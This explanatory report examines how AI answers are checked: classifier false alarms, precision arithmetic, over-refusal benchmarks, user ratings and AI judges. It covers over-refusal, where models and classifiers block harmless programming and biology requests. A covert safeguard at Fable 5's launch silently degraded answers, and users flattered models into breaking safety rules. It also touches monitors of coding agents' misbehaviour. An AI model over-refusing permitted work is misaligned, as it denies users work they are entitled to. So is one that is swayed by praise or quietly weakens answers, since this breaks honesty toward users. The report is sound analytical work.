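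Six months later, users in the thread *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded* (2026) complained that they had selected GPT-5.6 Sol but received answers from a smaller model while the label still showed Sol. OpenAI replied that it may limit access to some models because of account activity, and declined to give details of its checks. A benchmark of GPT-5.6 Sol could not have detected this, because the model was working normally and these users weren't getting it.

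## When the check is wrong: good answers flagged, blocked or refused

In April 2026, OpenAI's check for hateful content flagged translations that the company's policies permit. On a set of difficult prompts, 86.8% of answers from its new model, GPT-5.5, passed the check, compared with 94.3% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI found that requests to translate text with disallowed content had caused the lower score. A user might need such a translation to find out what an abusive message says. OpenAI published no corrected score, but if GPT-5.5's true failure rate was the same as the 5.7% measured for GPT-5.4, about 57% of the flags on its answers were false alarms.

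GPT-5.5 also appeared to fabricate facts more often than GPT-5.4 in replayed ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI suspected false alarms here too, caused by the software that removes personal details before grading. OpenAI did not explain how, but the software may change a name in the user's message and not in the answer, making an accurate answer look invented. OpenAI thought the problem might affect the two models differently, so even the comparison between them is doubtful.

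OpenAI had reason to investigate both results because they made the new model look bad. Companies have less reason to investigate a good score, so published results probably contain more uncorrected misses than uncorrected false alarms.

Some apparent false alarms are mistakes in the grading used to score a monitor. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a test in which a monitor checked the model's reasoning for signs that it had used a hint, while a separate grader checked whether the hint had affected the final answer. The test counted a false alarm when the monitor flagged a case and the grader found no effect. When staff read these cases, they found that the reasoning often mentioned the hint and appeared to use it. OpenAI dropped the test until it could improve the grading.

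### Quality and policy

Quality checks, such as those for fabricated facts, assess whether an answer is good for the person who asked. Policy checks, such as those for hateful content, assess whether the system should give the answer at all. A quality flag is wrong if the answer was accurate and useful, and a policy flag is wrong if the policy permits the answer. A user who knew all the relevant facts could settle most disputes about quality, but their approval would settle much less about policy, because the rule may exist to protect other people or a user in crisis.

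A company can turn a correct flag into a false alarm by changing its policy. Anthropic's safeguards were meant to stop its model Claude Fable 5 from searching source code for security flaws. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released that September, the company allows such searches for everyone. A flag on a programmer's harmless request for such a search would have been correct in August and wrong in September. Users, who mostly don't know the policy, would have found the flag equally annoying in both months.

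### Thresholds and rare faults

A classifier usually scores each answer and flags those above a threshold the operator chooses. Lowering the threshold catches more faults but also flags more good answers.

OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents rates misbehaviour from 0 to 4, and people mainly review cases rated 3 or 4. Of 63 real transcripts that OpenAI considered borderline 3s, the monitor rated 69% at 3 or higher and 98.2% at 2 or higher. Lowering the review threshold to 2 would therefore catch nearly all of them. OpenAI doesn't report how many harmless transcripts also score 2, so outsiders can't tell how much extra reading this would require.

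Precision also depends on how common faults are, as it did for OpenAI's deception monitor. In the invented help-desk example, the checks caught 25% of the faulty answers and wrongly flagged 2% of the good ones. With 1,200 faults in 10,000 answers, 300 of the 476 flags were right, or 63%. Suppose the company then improves the chatbot so that it makes only 120 faults in 10,000 answers, without changing the checks. They now catch 30 faults and wrongly flag about 198 of the 9,880 good answers, so only 13% of the 228 flags are right.

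In general, if *b* is the share of answers that are faulty, *r* the share of faults caught and *a* the share of good answers wrongly flagged:

share of flags that are right = *rb* ÷ (*rb* + *a*(1 − *b*))

The table adds a stricter and a looser threshold, with invented detection rates.

| Threshold | Faults caught | Good answers flagged | Flags that are right, 1,200 faults | Flags that are right, 120 faults |
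|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10% | 0.2% | 87% | 38% |
| Middle | 25% | 2% | 63% | 13% |
| Low | 50% | 10% | 41% | 6% |

At every threshold, a flag is less likely to be correct when the check is applied to the better chatbot. Staff who find that seven flags in eight are wrong may start to ignore them, even though the check works as well as before.

Some real faults are much rarer than 120 in 10,000. OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's answers would be marked as potentially breaking its harassment policy, before other safeguards. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of such answers and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million answers, it would catch 504 of the 560 violations and raise 9,994 false alarms, so about 5% of its flags would be right. For half the flags to be right, it could wrongly flag only about one harmless answer in 2,000. The 0.056% estimate comes from automatic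 labels. If the labeller wrongly marked one harmless answer in 5,000, false alarms would make up more than a third of the estimate.

A second check can reduce the number of wrong flags. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes how Anthropic screens requests to its model Claude Opus 5 for cybersecurity risks. A quick probe reads the model's internal activity on every request and passes anything suspicious to a second model, which assesses the text. If a second check on the 228 help-desk flags kept 90% of the correct ones and removed 90% of the wrong ones, 27 of the remaining 47 flags (57%) would be correct. The gain would be smaller if both checks tended to make the same mistakes.

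### Blocked requests to Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers to detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. If a classifier flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and sometimes affected harmless requests. It did not say how many of the flagged requests were harmless, so the share of sessions wrongly interrupted is known only to be below 5%.

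Many of these interruptions were deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to block some requests it knows are probably harmless, to be surer of catching the dangerous ones. The company calls this a safety margin and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. A new cybersecurity classifier, introduced when the model returned on 1 July after a suspension, flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

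According to the blog Rentier Digital, the benchmark project BridgeMind reran its tests the day after the change, and Fable 5's debugging score fell from 86.2 to 25.9. The safeguards sent nine of the 12 debugging tasks to Opus 4.8, and BridgeMind scored each of those as zero, although a user would have received Opus 4.8's answer. Twelve tasks are too few to estimate how often this would happen in real work. But a programmer who judged Fable 5 by its results that day could easily have concluded that the model had got worse.

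The biology classifier was broader still. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users. In August it rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85% in its tests. People should now have less trouble asking about symptoms or lab results. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests and dual-use ones, which could serve good or bad ends. If the update let through only requests that Anthropic is happy to answer, about 85% of the earlier blocks in those tests stopped acceptable requests.

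Moving the threshold alone could not have done this without letting more dangerous requests through. Anthropic changed which requests the classifier could tell apart, which took weeks of work and advice from experts.

ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* reports a 60% reduction in cybersecurity false positives for Fable 5.1, but this may overstate the improvement for users. In June, Anthropic used "false positives" for harmless requests that the classifier blocked because of its safety margin. The September system card defines them as uses that "the classifier is not intended to block", and says the company chose a wider safety margin because the model was more capable. If the 60% figure uses the September definition, it excludes harmless requests inside that margin, because the classifier is intended to block them.

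Imprecise safeguards may also lower a model's benchmark scores. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) notes that Fable scored 55.8% and Mythos 60.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 technical tasks in fields such as physics simulation and formal proofs. Anthropic attributes this gap of about three tasks to interventions by its earlier, less precise cybersecurity safeguards. Each score has a standard error of about two points, and chance could produce a gap nearly as large. Anthropic's explanation is therefore stronger evidence of the safeguards' effect than the scores themselves.

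### Tests for over-refusal

The model itself can also refuse a harmless request, with no separate classifier involved, which researchers call over-refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of "How to kill a python process", which is about stopping a computer program but contains the word "kill" and the name of an animal. Training a model to refuse more harmful requests can also make it refuse more harmless ones like this.

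XSTest and OR-Bench are two well-known tests of whether models refuse harmless prompts. XSTest has 250 safe prompts written by hand, and OR-Bench has 80,000 prompts that seem toxic but are harmless (*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, 2026). *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) gave six models prompts from several older tests of this kind and found that the models' scores were close to the best possible, so these tests no longer distinguish much between models.

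A model can pass a test for over-refusal while the product still turns users away. Anthropic reported very low rates of over-refusal for Fable 5 on topics such as user wellbeing, and reported in its September card that the next version rarely over-refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects. Those tests measured the model's own behaviour, not the separate classifiers that interrupted programmers and biology students.

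A low refusal rate is also ambiguous, because a model that refuses nothing gets a perfect score on harmless prompts. *RefusalBench* (2026) therefore adds a control. Its main set has 141 prompts about biological research, and a separate set has 15 that a well-aligned model should refuse at least 95% of the time. The benchmark ran each control prompt five times on each of 19 models. If two models each refuse 10% of the main set, but one refuses all 15 control prompts and the other refuses one or two, only the first distinguishes the prompts it should refuse from the rest.

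Some of the 141 prompts are dual-use, so refusing them isn't clearly a mistake. The software looks for refusal phrases only in the first 600 characters, so it could miss an answer that starts helpfully but leaves out the important part. It also counts an empty reply as a refusal, which could instead be a technical fault.

### Whether the developer hears about it

A user who meets a wrongful refusal will naturally try to explain why the request is legitimate, but this can make another refusal more likely. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* tested small models that an organisation can run on its own computers, and found that stating legal authority could increase refusals of harmless requests. It cites a cybersecurity study in which saying that the work was authorised had the same effect. The models may associate words such as "police" or "penetration test" more with harmful requests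 than with legitimate ones. Larger commercial models may behave differently.

The user may also not know what caused the block. Anthropic's checks on Opus 5 cover everything the model reads, including saved memory, files and search results, so a user can trigger a block without typing anything suspicious. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks "Hello" in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* describes a bug report about a session in which the user had written only "hello!". The article also lists other public reports of harmless messages being blocked, though its headline is misleading because the 5% covers every kind of block.

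Developers hear about some mistaken blocks and refusals from customers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) presents the changes to its safeguards as partly a response to customer feedback. The company also keeps traffic to its most capable models for 30 days, partly to find false positives. It has not said what share of wrongly blocked users complain, rephrase the request or go elsewhere. Research on transcripts can miss these users too, as the first version of Potts and Sudhof's study did by leaving out immediate refusals.

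Users can complain about a safeguard only if they know it has intervened. At launch, Fable 5 also had a hidden safeguard against helping with advanced AI development. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that this safeguard weakened the model's answers without notifying the user, in an estimated 0.03% of traffic. AI researchers protested within hours, after finding a paragraph about it in the 319-page system card. They were objecting to the policy, so their protest isn't evidence that anyone had noticed a weakened answer.

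Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), it said that people can probe visible safeguards, so these must be robust, whereas hidden ones can be narrower and cause "very few false positives". That is an advantage, but users could not have confirmed it. The hidden safeguard would itself have caused a silent failure for anyone it wrongly flagged, who would have received a poorer answer and probably blamed the model or their own question. After the change, the company warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

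### When other people could be harmed

A wrongly blocked user is right that the answer would have been good for them, but the company still has to decide how to treat everyone who sends a similar request. In its August post, Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. A request to work on such a compound could come from a chemist or from someone planning a poisoning, who has good reason to write like a chemist.

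Suppose that a request is harmful with probability *p*, that blocking a harmful request prevents harm *H*, and that blocking a legitimate one costs *C*. Blocking is worthwhile on average if:

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*

With 30 correct flags and 198 false alarms, blocking flagged answers is worthwhile only if stopping one harmful answer matters more than losing 6.6 good ones. It would make little sense for a help desk whose typical fault is giving the wrong opening time. If the fault could help someone make a biological weapon, blocking might be justified even if only one block in 10,000 were correct. A policy check can therefore be worth running at a precision that would make a quality check useless.

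In this argument, *H* must be the harm that the block prevents, which may be small if the same information is available elsewhere. Anthropic introduced its stricter July classifier after researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities, but Anthropic's own tests showed that many less capable models could find the same ones. Blocking those answers probably prevented little harm, and it interrupted programmers' work. Anthropic argues that a wide margin also makes it harder to reach the dangerous abilities that other models lack. Outsiders can't easily weigh that benefit against the interruptions, because the company hasn't published how many harmful requests the classifier stopped, or how many harmless ones.

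Companies can reduce the conflict by checking who is asking. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic keeps strong safeguards on the public model but lets organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research apply for the less restricted one. A drug company can reasonably apply, but a student with one question about snake venom probably won't.

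## Measuring what users think of an answer: ratings, behaviour and AI judges

A programmer whose harmless request sets off a safeguard knows at once that the answer is useless, but the company finds out only if the programmer complains or behaves in a way that reveals it. Many products put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer to make complaining easy, but few people click them.

Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, measured how rarely users rate answers. They studied Cider Chat, an assistant in the software that Google's engineers use to write code. Over nine weeks in spring 2025, a random sample of 372 users sent it about 36,000 messages in 6,300 conversations. They rated about 200 answers (0.6%), in about 120 conversations (2%). Even if each rated conversation came from a different user, about two-thirds of the users rated nothing in that time.

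The team then tried to infer people's opinions from their follow-up messages. A language model labelled the tone of each one on a five-point scale from extremely negative to extremely positive. Programmers often paste in error messages, which the model tended to mistake for anger, so a second step picked out the words the person had written. The method could assess 67% of conversations. About 7% of all messages had a negative tone and 1% a positive one, making this signal 13 times as common as a thumbs rating.

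Two of the researchers also labelled samples of 50 messages per category by hand. The program agreed with them 75% of the time overall, with 85% agreement for negative messages, 75% for neutral and 69% for positive. The neutral figure matters most because neutral messages are so common. If the researchers sampled by the program's labels, as their description suggests, then for every 1,000 messages the program correctly finds a tone in about 67 and wrongly labels about 190 as neutral. It would therefore catch only about a quarter of the messages in which a person can detect approval or annoyance, though the sample is small and the true share could be anywhere from a fifth to two-fifths. The program is good enough for finding examples of frustration to read, which is the use Nam and colleagues recommend, but not for counting frustrated users.

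The method leaves out the third of conversations in which the programmer wrote only once, which probably include some of the assistant's best and worst results. It also can't cover the last answer in longer conversations, and in total about 17% of answers had no message after them. The sample also excludes anyone who made ten or fewer requests in the nine weeks, roughly the half of users who used the assistant least. This removes people who were only trying the assistant out, but some of them may have stopped because they disliked it.

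### Who rates an answer, and when

A response rate of 0.6% is a problem mainly when the people who rate aren't typical. In a hypothetical example, 90% of answers satisfy the user. Satisfied users click thumbs-up 0.4% of the time, and dissatisfied users click thumbs-down 2% of the time. Of 100,000 answers, 360 get a thumbs-up and 200 get a thumbs-down. The response rate is 0.56%, close to Google's, and 36% of the ratings are negative, although only 10% of answers disappointed the user. If satisfied users were more likely to rate, the ratings would understate dissatisfaction instead. The company can't tell from the ratings alone which is happening.

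Ratings also depend on when users give them. A programmer who clicks thumbs-up straight away is judging only whether the code looks right. That click counts the same as one made after tests have shown that the code works, unless the company also records the delay. Early clicks are probably more common, because going back to rate an old answer interrupts other work.

Ratings can still be useful for comparing two versions of a product, because a bias that affects both equally will largely cancel out. It won't cancel out if the new version changes who responds. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) shows that speed can have this effect. The study analysed 324,029 conversations on compar:IA, a site where visitors compare answers from different models. Visitors were more likely to react to a message when the first answers came more slowly, by an estimated 1.7 percentage points (standard error 0.7) for each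 unit of slowness on a logarithmic scale. The method was designed to isolate the effect of waiting from other causes. A slower model could therefore collect more reactions than a faster one with equally good answers.

### Votes between two answers

Side-by-side votes remove the noise that arises when strict and generous users give the same answer different ratings, because each user only has to say which of two answers is better. The usual way to rank models from these votes is to give each model a strength score and assume that the gap between two scores determines how often one model beats the other.

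Length and style complicate this. Voters may prefer a longer answer, or one with neat headings, regardless of whether it is more accurate. An analyst can add a term for this to the model. If *p* is the chance that model A wins, *a* and *b* are the strengths of the two models, and *g* is the effect of length:

ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = (*a* − *b*) + *g* × (difference in length)

Suppose the two models are equally strong, but A writes longer answers and the extra length is worth 0.4 on this scale. A will win about 60% of the votes, and an analyst will conclude that A is the better model unless they include the length term.

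The correction can also remove credit that A deserves. If A's answers are longer because they contain a useful warning or a worked example, voters had a good reason to prefer them, but the length term treats those words the same as padding. The correction also doesn't adjust for confident errors that voters miss.

The people who vote also use chatbots differently from ordinary users. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared WildChat with conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people test models against each other. The Arena conversations were shorter and contained more edge cases and ill-defined tasks. Someone testing two models may ask a riddle they already know the answer to, but a person with a tax question usually doesn't know the answer and would find it much harder to vote for the accurate reply.

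### What the next message means

ChatGPT users seem far more satisfied than Google's engineers by a similar measure. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used a classifier that looks for satisfaction or dissatisfaction in the user's next message and labels the interaction good, bad or unknown. In a sample of about 1.1 million conversations, good interactions were about three times as common as bad ones in late 2024 and more than four times as common by July 2025. In Cider Chat, negative messages outnumbered positive ones by about seven to one.

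ChatGPT is unlikely to have been that much better than Google's assistant. The conversations covered different subjects, and the ratio of good to bad interactions varied by subject. It was more than seven to one for personal matters and role play, 2.7 to one for technical help, and 1.7 to one for images and other media. Users also notice bad code sooner than bad advice, so the ratio for personal matters may be high partly because faults there are harder to spot.

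Even for technical help, good interactions outnumbered bad ones, so subject matter can't be the whole explanation. The two classifiers probably also differ in what they count as good or bad. OpenAI has not disclosed its prompt, so outsiders can't check this by running the ChatGPT classifier on other conversations.

The rise from three to more than four good interactions for every bad one is easier to interpret because the same classifier produced both figures. A change in what people used ChatGPT for could explain only a small part of it. Requests for information or advice were more likely than other messages to get a good label, and their share grew from about 46% in July 2024 to 51.6% a year later. But if the ratio were five for such requests and three for all other messages, that growth would raise the overall ratio only from about 3.7 to 3.8. Most of the rise must have another cause,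 such as better answers or users who had learned what to ask for.

How much feedback researchers find depends heavily on what they count. Liu and colleagues read 34 WildChat conversations closely and labelled the user's second message as feedback on the first answer in 30 of them. In Cider Chat, only about 8% of messages had a positive or negative tone. The main reason for the difference is that Liu and colleagues count any message showing that the first answer did not fully satisfy the user. They would label "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as negative feedback, but a program that looks for emotion would classify it as neutral.

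That request may also mean that the user likes the plot and wants to finish it. Rephrasing is also ambiguous, because someone may reword a question after a bad answer, or after a good answer that showed them what they really wanted to ask. A long conversation can mean interest or trouble, depending on the product. *Worth the Wait?* treats a drop in second questions as a drawback of slow answers, assuming that an engaged visitor asks more. In Cider Chat, however, conversations with a negative tone averaged about ten messages, and neutral ones about four.

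Automatic detection adds more error. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, an older and cheaper model, label whole conversations, it found 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged did contain feedback. Newer models may do better. People don't fully agree on these labels, though. Two of the researchers independently labelled about half the conversations and reached a kappa of 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback at all.

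Praise is also unreliable because users sometimes praise a model for going along with requests it should have refused. Liu and colleagues found this when they read some of the prompts that led to praise, which were slightly more toxic than average. In the Arena data, many people were trying to break the model's safety rules and used compliments to encourage it. A company that trained on praised answers without filtering them would teach its model to comply with such requests.

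### Training on complaints

Liu and colleagues also tested whether complaints could improve a model. For questions where the original answer had drawn a complaint, they had GPT-4o-mini write two sets of new answers, one that took the complaint into account and one written without it. They then trained small models on each set.

On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, the model Vicuna-7B scored 6.86 after training on answers that addressed WildChat users' complaints and 6.38 after training on answers that didn't. On WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests, it scored only 23.4 after training on the answers that addressed complaints, compared with 28.0 after training on the others and 26.0 before either kind of training. Liu and colleagues suggest that learning to guess at unspoken wishes may make a model worse at following precise instructions. They conclude that user feedback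 is a noisy signal for training.

However, AI judges produced all these scores, and a judge that overlooks the improvement will make the feedback look useless. Liu and colleagues' results hint at this. They used a reward model, which predicts how much people will like an answer, to compare the two sets of answers directly. When given the user's complaint, the model preferred the answers that took it into account in 48% of comparisons. When given only the original question, it preferred those same answers in 19%.

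Don-Yehiya and colleagues made this the basis of their reply. They had models revise faulty answers with and without the user's feedback. On real conversations, feedback raised the share of problems that Gemini 3 Flash fixed from 70% to 89%, and the share that a much smaller model fixed from 26% to 53%. They then selected the cases in which only the revision with feedback had fixed the problem, and asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which revision was better. It chose the fixed one in 34% of Gemini 3 Flash's cases and 54% of the smaller model's. (Calling a tie counted as a mistake.)

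The 34% is uncertain because an AI judge also decided which revisions had fixed the problem, and on real conversations that judge agreed only weakly with human annotators. The results for planted errors are more reliable. When two answers differed only in the planted error, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the correct one at least 96.6% of the time. When only one of two full revisions by Gemini 3 Flash had removed the error, it chose that revision 54.6% of the time.

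Style explains part of that drop. Without feedback, the revising model made more changes to tone, length and formatting, and the judge tended to reward them. The cases were also unusually hard, because Gemini 3 Flash had failed to find these errors by itself, and a related model may well miss them too. Both explanations are a problem for a developer who uses an AI judge to decide whether complaints are worth acting on. The judge is weakest on errors that a model can't find alone, which is where the developer most needs users' help.

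### Clicks, reading time and rephrased searches

Users' behaviour can also indicate what they think of an answer, even when they don't write a message. Search companies have long treated more than 30 seconds on a page as a sign that the page was useful. This rule fails when an AI overview, a generated summary, appears above the search results. If someone reads the overview and then spends two minutes on a web page, the overview may have left out what they needed or made them curious about something else.

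Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, tested how well such behaviour predicts satisfaction. They collected 6,589 searches from about 5,400 users of a commercial search engine. A pop-up under each overview asked people how satisfied they were with the overview, from 1 to 5, so the data include only those who answered. The logs recorded how long each overview and search result was on screen, which results people clicked, and what they searched for next.

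Their own method, STaRS, uses a language model to interpret each action in context. For a click, the model is given the query, the overview and the page the person opened, and classifies the click as suggesting satisfaction, dissatisfaction or neither. It then combines these interpretations into a predicted rating. In training, it was rewarded for predicting close to the user's actual rating and for interpreting the most influential actions as a stronger model did. The table compares STaRS with other methods on 1,318 searches not used in its training.

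| Method | What it uses | Correlation with users' ratings | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGAs faithfulness score | Text only | 0.04 | 2.78 |
| TruLens answer-relevance score | Text only | 0.32 | 1.49 |
| AI judge asked to predict the rating | Text only | 0.35 | 1.36 |
| Fixed rule for clicks and rephrasing | Behaviour and a quality score | 0.18 | 1.45 |
| Fixed rule for time spent | Behaviour and a quality score | 0.29 | 1.33 |
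| Best conventional trained model, by error | Behaviour and a quality score | 0.41 | 1.23 |
| STaRS | Text and behaviour | 0.46 | 1.08 |

The fixed rules followed users' ratings less closely than an AI judge that had no data on the user's behaviour, although the rule for time spent had a slightly smaller average error. Behaviour clearly helped only when a model was trained to interpret it in this setting. Even STaRS accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in ratings (0.46² = 0.21), and its average error is a whole point on a five-point scale, which is too imprecise to decide whether a particular person was satisfied.

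Errors of this size may average out when a company compares thousands of searches, but only if each action means the same in both versions of the product. Longer overviews take longer to read, so a version that doubled their length could appear to hold users' interest better even if users liked it less.

In the first row of the table, faithfulness scores, which estimate whether an overview's sources support its claims, had almost no relation to how satisfied users were. This comes close to the central problem of silent failure. Users may not have noticed unsupported claims, but a poor grader would produce the same result, and some of these graders were poor. The published figures for a similar measure, TruLens groundedness, imply that it gave almost every overview the same one of five possible scores, and a score that varies so little can't track users' opinions even if they do notice unsupported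 claims.

Return visits are a slower and vaguer measure of what users think. In Cider Chat, users whose messages had a more negative tone in the first four weeks were less likely to use the assistant in the next four, but the correlation was only 0.15, so tone accounted for about 2% of the variation. Engineers may return to a tool they dislike because it is built into the software they work in, or stop using one they like because a project has ended. On compar:IA, each unit of slowness in answers reduced second questions by about two percentage points but had no measurable effect on whether visitors returned on another day within a week. A company that tracked only return visits would have missed the irritation. Return visits can also make a product seem better than it is, as when people came back more often for the flattering GPT-4o update.

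### Four AI judges and 21 researchers

If an AI judge could predict what users would think, a company could test every new version on thousands of simulated users overnight. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with interviews of real users. They built MyScholarQA, a "deep research" tool that searches scientific papers and writes a long report. It infers a profile of the user's interests from a few papers they choose, suggests ways to tailor the report to it, and carries out the suggestions the user accepts.

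In tests with simulated users and AI judges, the tool had the highest score of six systems on three of five measures of report quality. Given a user's profile, the judges preferred its tailored suggestions to generic ones more than 90% of the time, but five real users who tried an early version liked the two kinds about equally often. Five people are too few for a firm conclusion. However, the judges were checking whether suggestions fitted the profile, and a user may not want a suggestion that does.

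In the main study, 21 computer scientists each spent 90 minutes with the tool, asked it their own questions and explained their ratings aloud. They were satisfied with 73% of what it produced. Among the rest, Balepur and colleagues found nine common faults that none of their automated measures had detected. Some profiles applied something true of one paper to all of the person's work. Some suggestions would have narrowed the report too much, and some reports were too vague to be useful to an expert.

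The researchers then tested whether AI judges could catch these faults when told what to look for. For each fault, they matched every output that a user had disliked for that reason with two that the same user had liked. Four judges received the definition of the fault, six examples and the information the user had seen, and predicted whether the user would like each output. No judge did significantly better on any fault than always guessing "liked", which would be right two-thirds of the time.

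This result is discouraging, but the test was hard to pass. For a fault with 20 disliked outputs, there would be 60 cases, and always guessing "liked" would get 40 right. A judge would need at least 47 (78%) to beat that convincingly, and more after the study's correction for multiple comparisons. A useful judge can also have low accuracy. One that found 10 of the 20 disliked outputs and wrongly flagged 10 of the 40 liked ones would also get 40 right, although always guessing "liked" finds none of the disliked outputs. The study shows that these judges can't replace users, but their flags might still help someone looking for problems.

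The users' verdicts reflected their trust in the tool as well as the quality of its suggestions. Some rejected a suggestion because they doubted that the tool could carry it out. One skipped the more complex suggestions until the tool had shown that it "understood the basics". In such cases, an AI judge that correctly recognised a good suggestion would have counted as wrong, because it had no information about how much the user trusted the tool.

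### Giving the judge a user's history

Attempts to model user satisfaction go back at least to PARADISE, Walker and colleagues' 1997 framework for spoken dialogue systems. It related users' ratings of their own conversations to measures such as whether the task succeeded. Because each rating covered a whole conversation, PARADISE couldn't identify which reply had annoyed someone. It also didn't allow for differences between users.

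Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, tried to add both. They had 90 people rate, from 1 to 5, the 6,474 replies they had received in Chinese conversations about planning tasks, such as trips and gifts. A language model then predicts each person's ratings in one type of task from their ratings in the others. It compares replies the person rated 3 with those they rated 4 to infer what that person considers good enough, and compares 4s with 5s to infer what they consider excellent. It then rates the new replies by those standards.

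The last step adjusts for how strictly each user rates. The program ranks its own scores and converts them to ratings in the same proportions the user gave in the past. For example, if a user gave a 5 to half of all earlier replies, the top half of the new ones also get a 5. The table shows how closely several methods matched the real ratings. The last column scores how well each method detected dissatisfaction, taking into account both missed cases and false alarms, with a maximum of 1.

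| Method | Correlation with users' ratings | Detecting dissatisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge with a few examples | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| AI judge with a detailed rubric (Prometheus style) | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Copying the same user's rating of a similar earlier reply | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| AI judge with the user's history | 0.36 | 0.37 |

The method in the third row did not judge the new reply, yet it correlated better with users' ratings than any judge that read the reply without knowing the user, though the judge with a few examples was slightly better at detecting dissatisfaction. Much of the variation in ratings must therefore come from people's habits, since some give a 5 to anything acceptable and others almost never do. Learning those habits could account for most of the improvement in correlation. Reading the reply helped more clearly with detecting dissatisfaction, raising the score from 0.24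 to 0.37.

All these judges used Qwen3-8B, a small model. In a test on 20 users, GPT-5.4-mini, given the same history, reached a correlation of 0.42, compared with roughly 0.35 for Qwen3-8B. A better model evidently helps, but still leaves most of the variation unexplained.

The researchers then used the Qwen3-8B judge to rank seven newer models by how well they would satisfy these users. Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked above GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. No user saw any of the answers. If the judge's errors are random, they may largely cancel out over the 300 replies for each model. But if it scores a certain style higher than the users would, the ranking partly reflects that bias. Wang, Guo and colleagues recommend the benchmark for screening models before a user study, which is a reasonable use for a judge this imprecise.

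### When judges and people agree

Some studies report much better agreement. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), paid annotators and two AI judges read 175 pairs of conversations and chose the system that the user would find more satisfying. On average, a judge agreed with an annotator 59.0% of the time, while two annotators agreed with each other only 47.4% of the time. On the 74% of pairs where the two judges agreed, they matched the annotators' choices 83.2% of the time, excluding ties.

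These annotators were guessing at the user's satisfaction from a transcript. They used the same criteria as the judges, which excluded whether the task had succeeded. An AI judge can evidently imitate an informed outsider, but outsiders and users may disagree. In the deep-research study, the judges had to predict what 21 particular people thought of text about their own work.

Ties also make the judges look better than they are. The annotators called a tie in 22% of their ratings, while the judges almost never did. Two annotators often disagree because one calls a tie and the other doesn't, which happens less often between an annotator and a judge. If the annotators' ties were independent, this difference would account for more than half of the gap between 59.0% and 47.4%.

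*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) identifies a related problem in software engineering studies, which often combine several people's ratings into one label and compare the AI judge's rating with that label. Suppose three people rate the readability of some code as 2, 3 and 4. A judge that answers 3 matches the combined label but agrees with only one of the three people. If researchers look only at disputed items like this one, the individual raters will seem unreliable and the judge will seem better than a human.

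For a fairer comparison, the study measured the judge against a person whose rating was not part of the label, on items with similar levels of human agreement. On three benchmarks, covering code summaries, readability and descriptions of code changes, the best judges from the original studies did worse overall than the person. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 were not consistently better than those judges, so better models won't necessarily solve the problem.

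These results are fairly consistent. AI judges do best when one answer is clearly better and the people they are compared with are also outsiders. They do worse when the verdict depends on who is asking, unless they have that person's past ratings or behaviour. A company may therefore find a judge adequate for ruling out an obviously worse version, but a small predicted gain in satisfaction needs confirmation from real users.

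### Opinions after the answer has been used

An AI judge that predicted ratings perfectly would still predict only what people think of an answer when they rate it. Someone may sincerely rate a travel plan 5 out of 5 on Monday, then discover on Saturday that the museum is closed. The rating still accurately measured their satisfaction on Monday.

In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), participants rank six pieces of advice twice, first by what the person asking would most want to hear now and then by what would help most in the longer run. The two rankings separate comfort from usefulness, which a single rating can't do. But as the study makes clear, the second ranking is still a forecast by someone who hasn't tried the advice.

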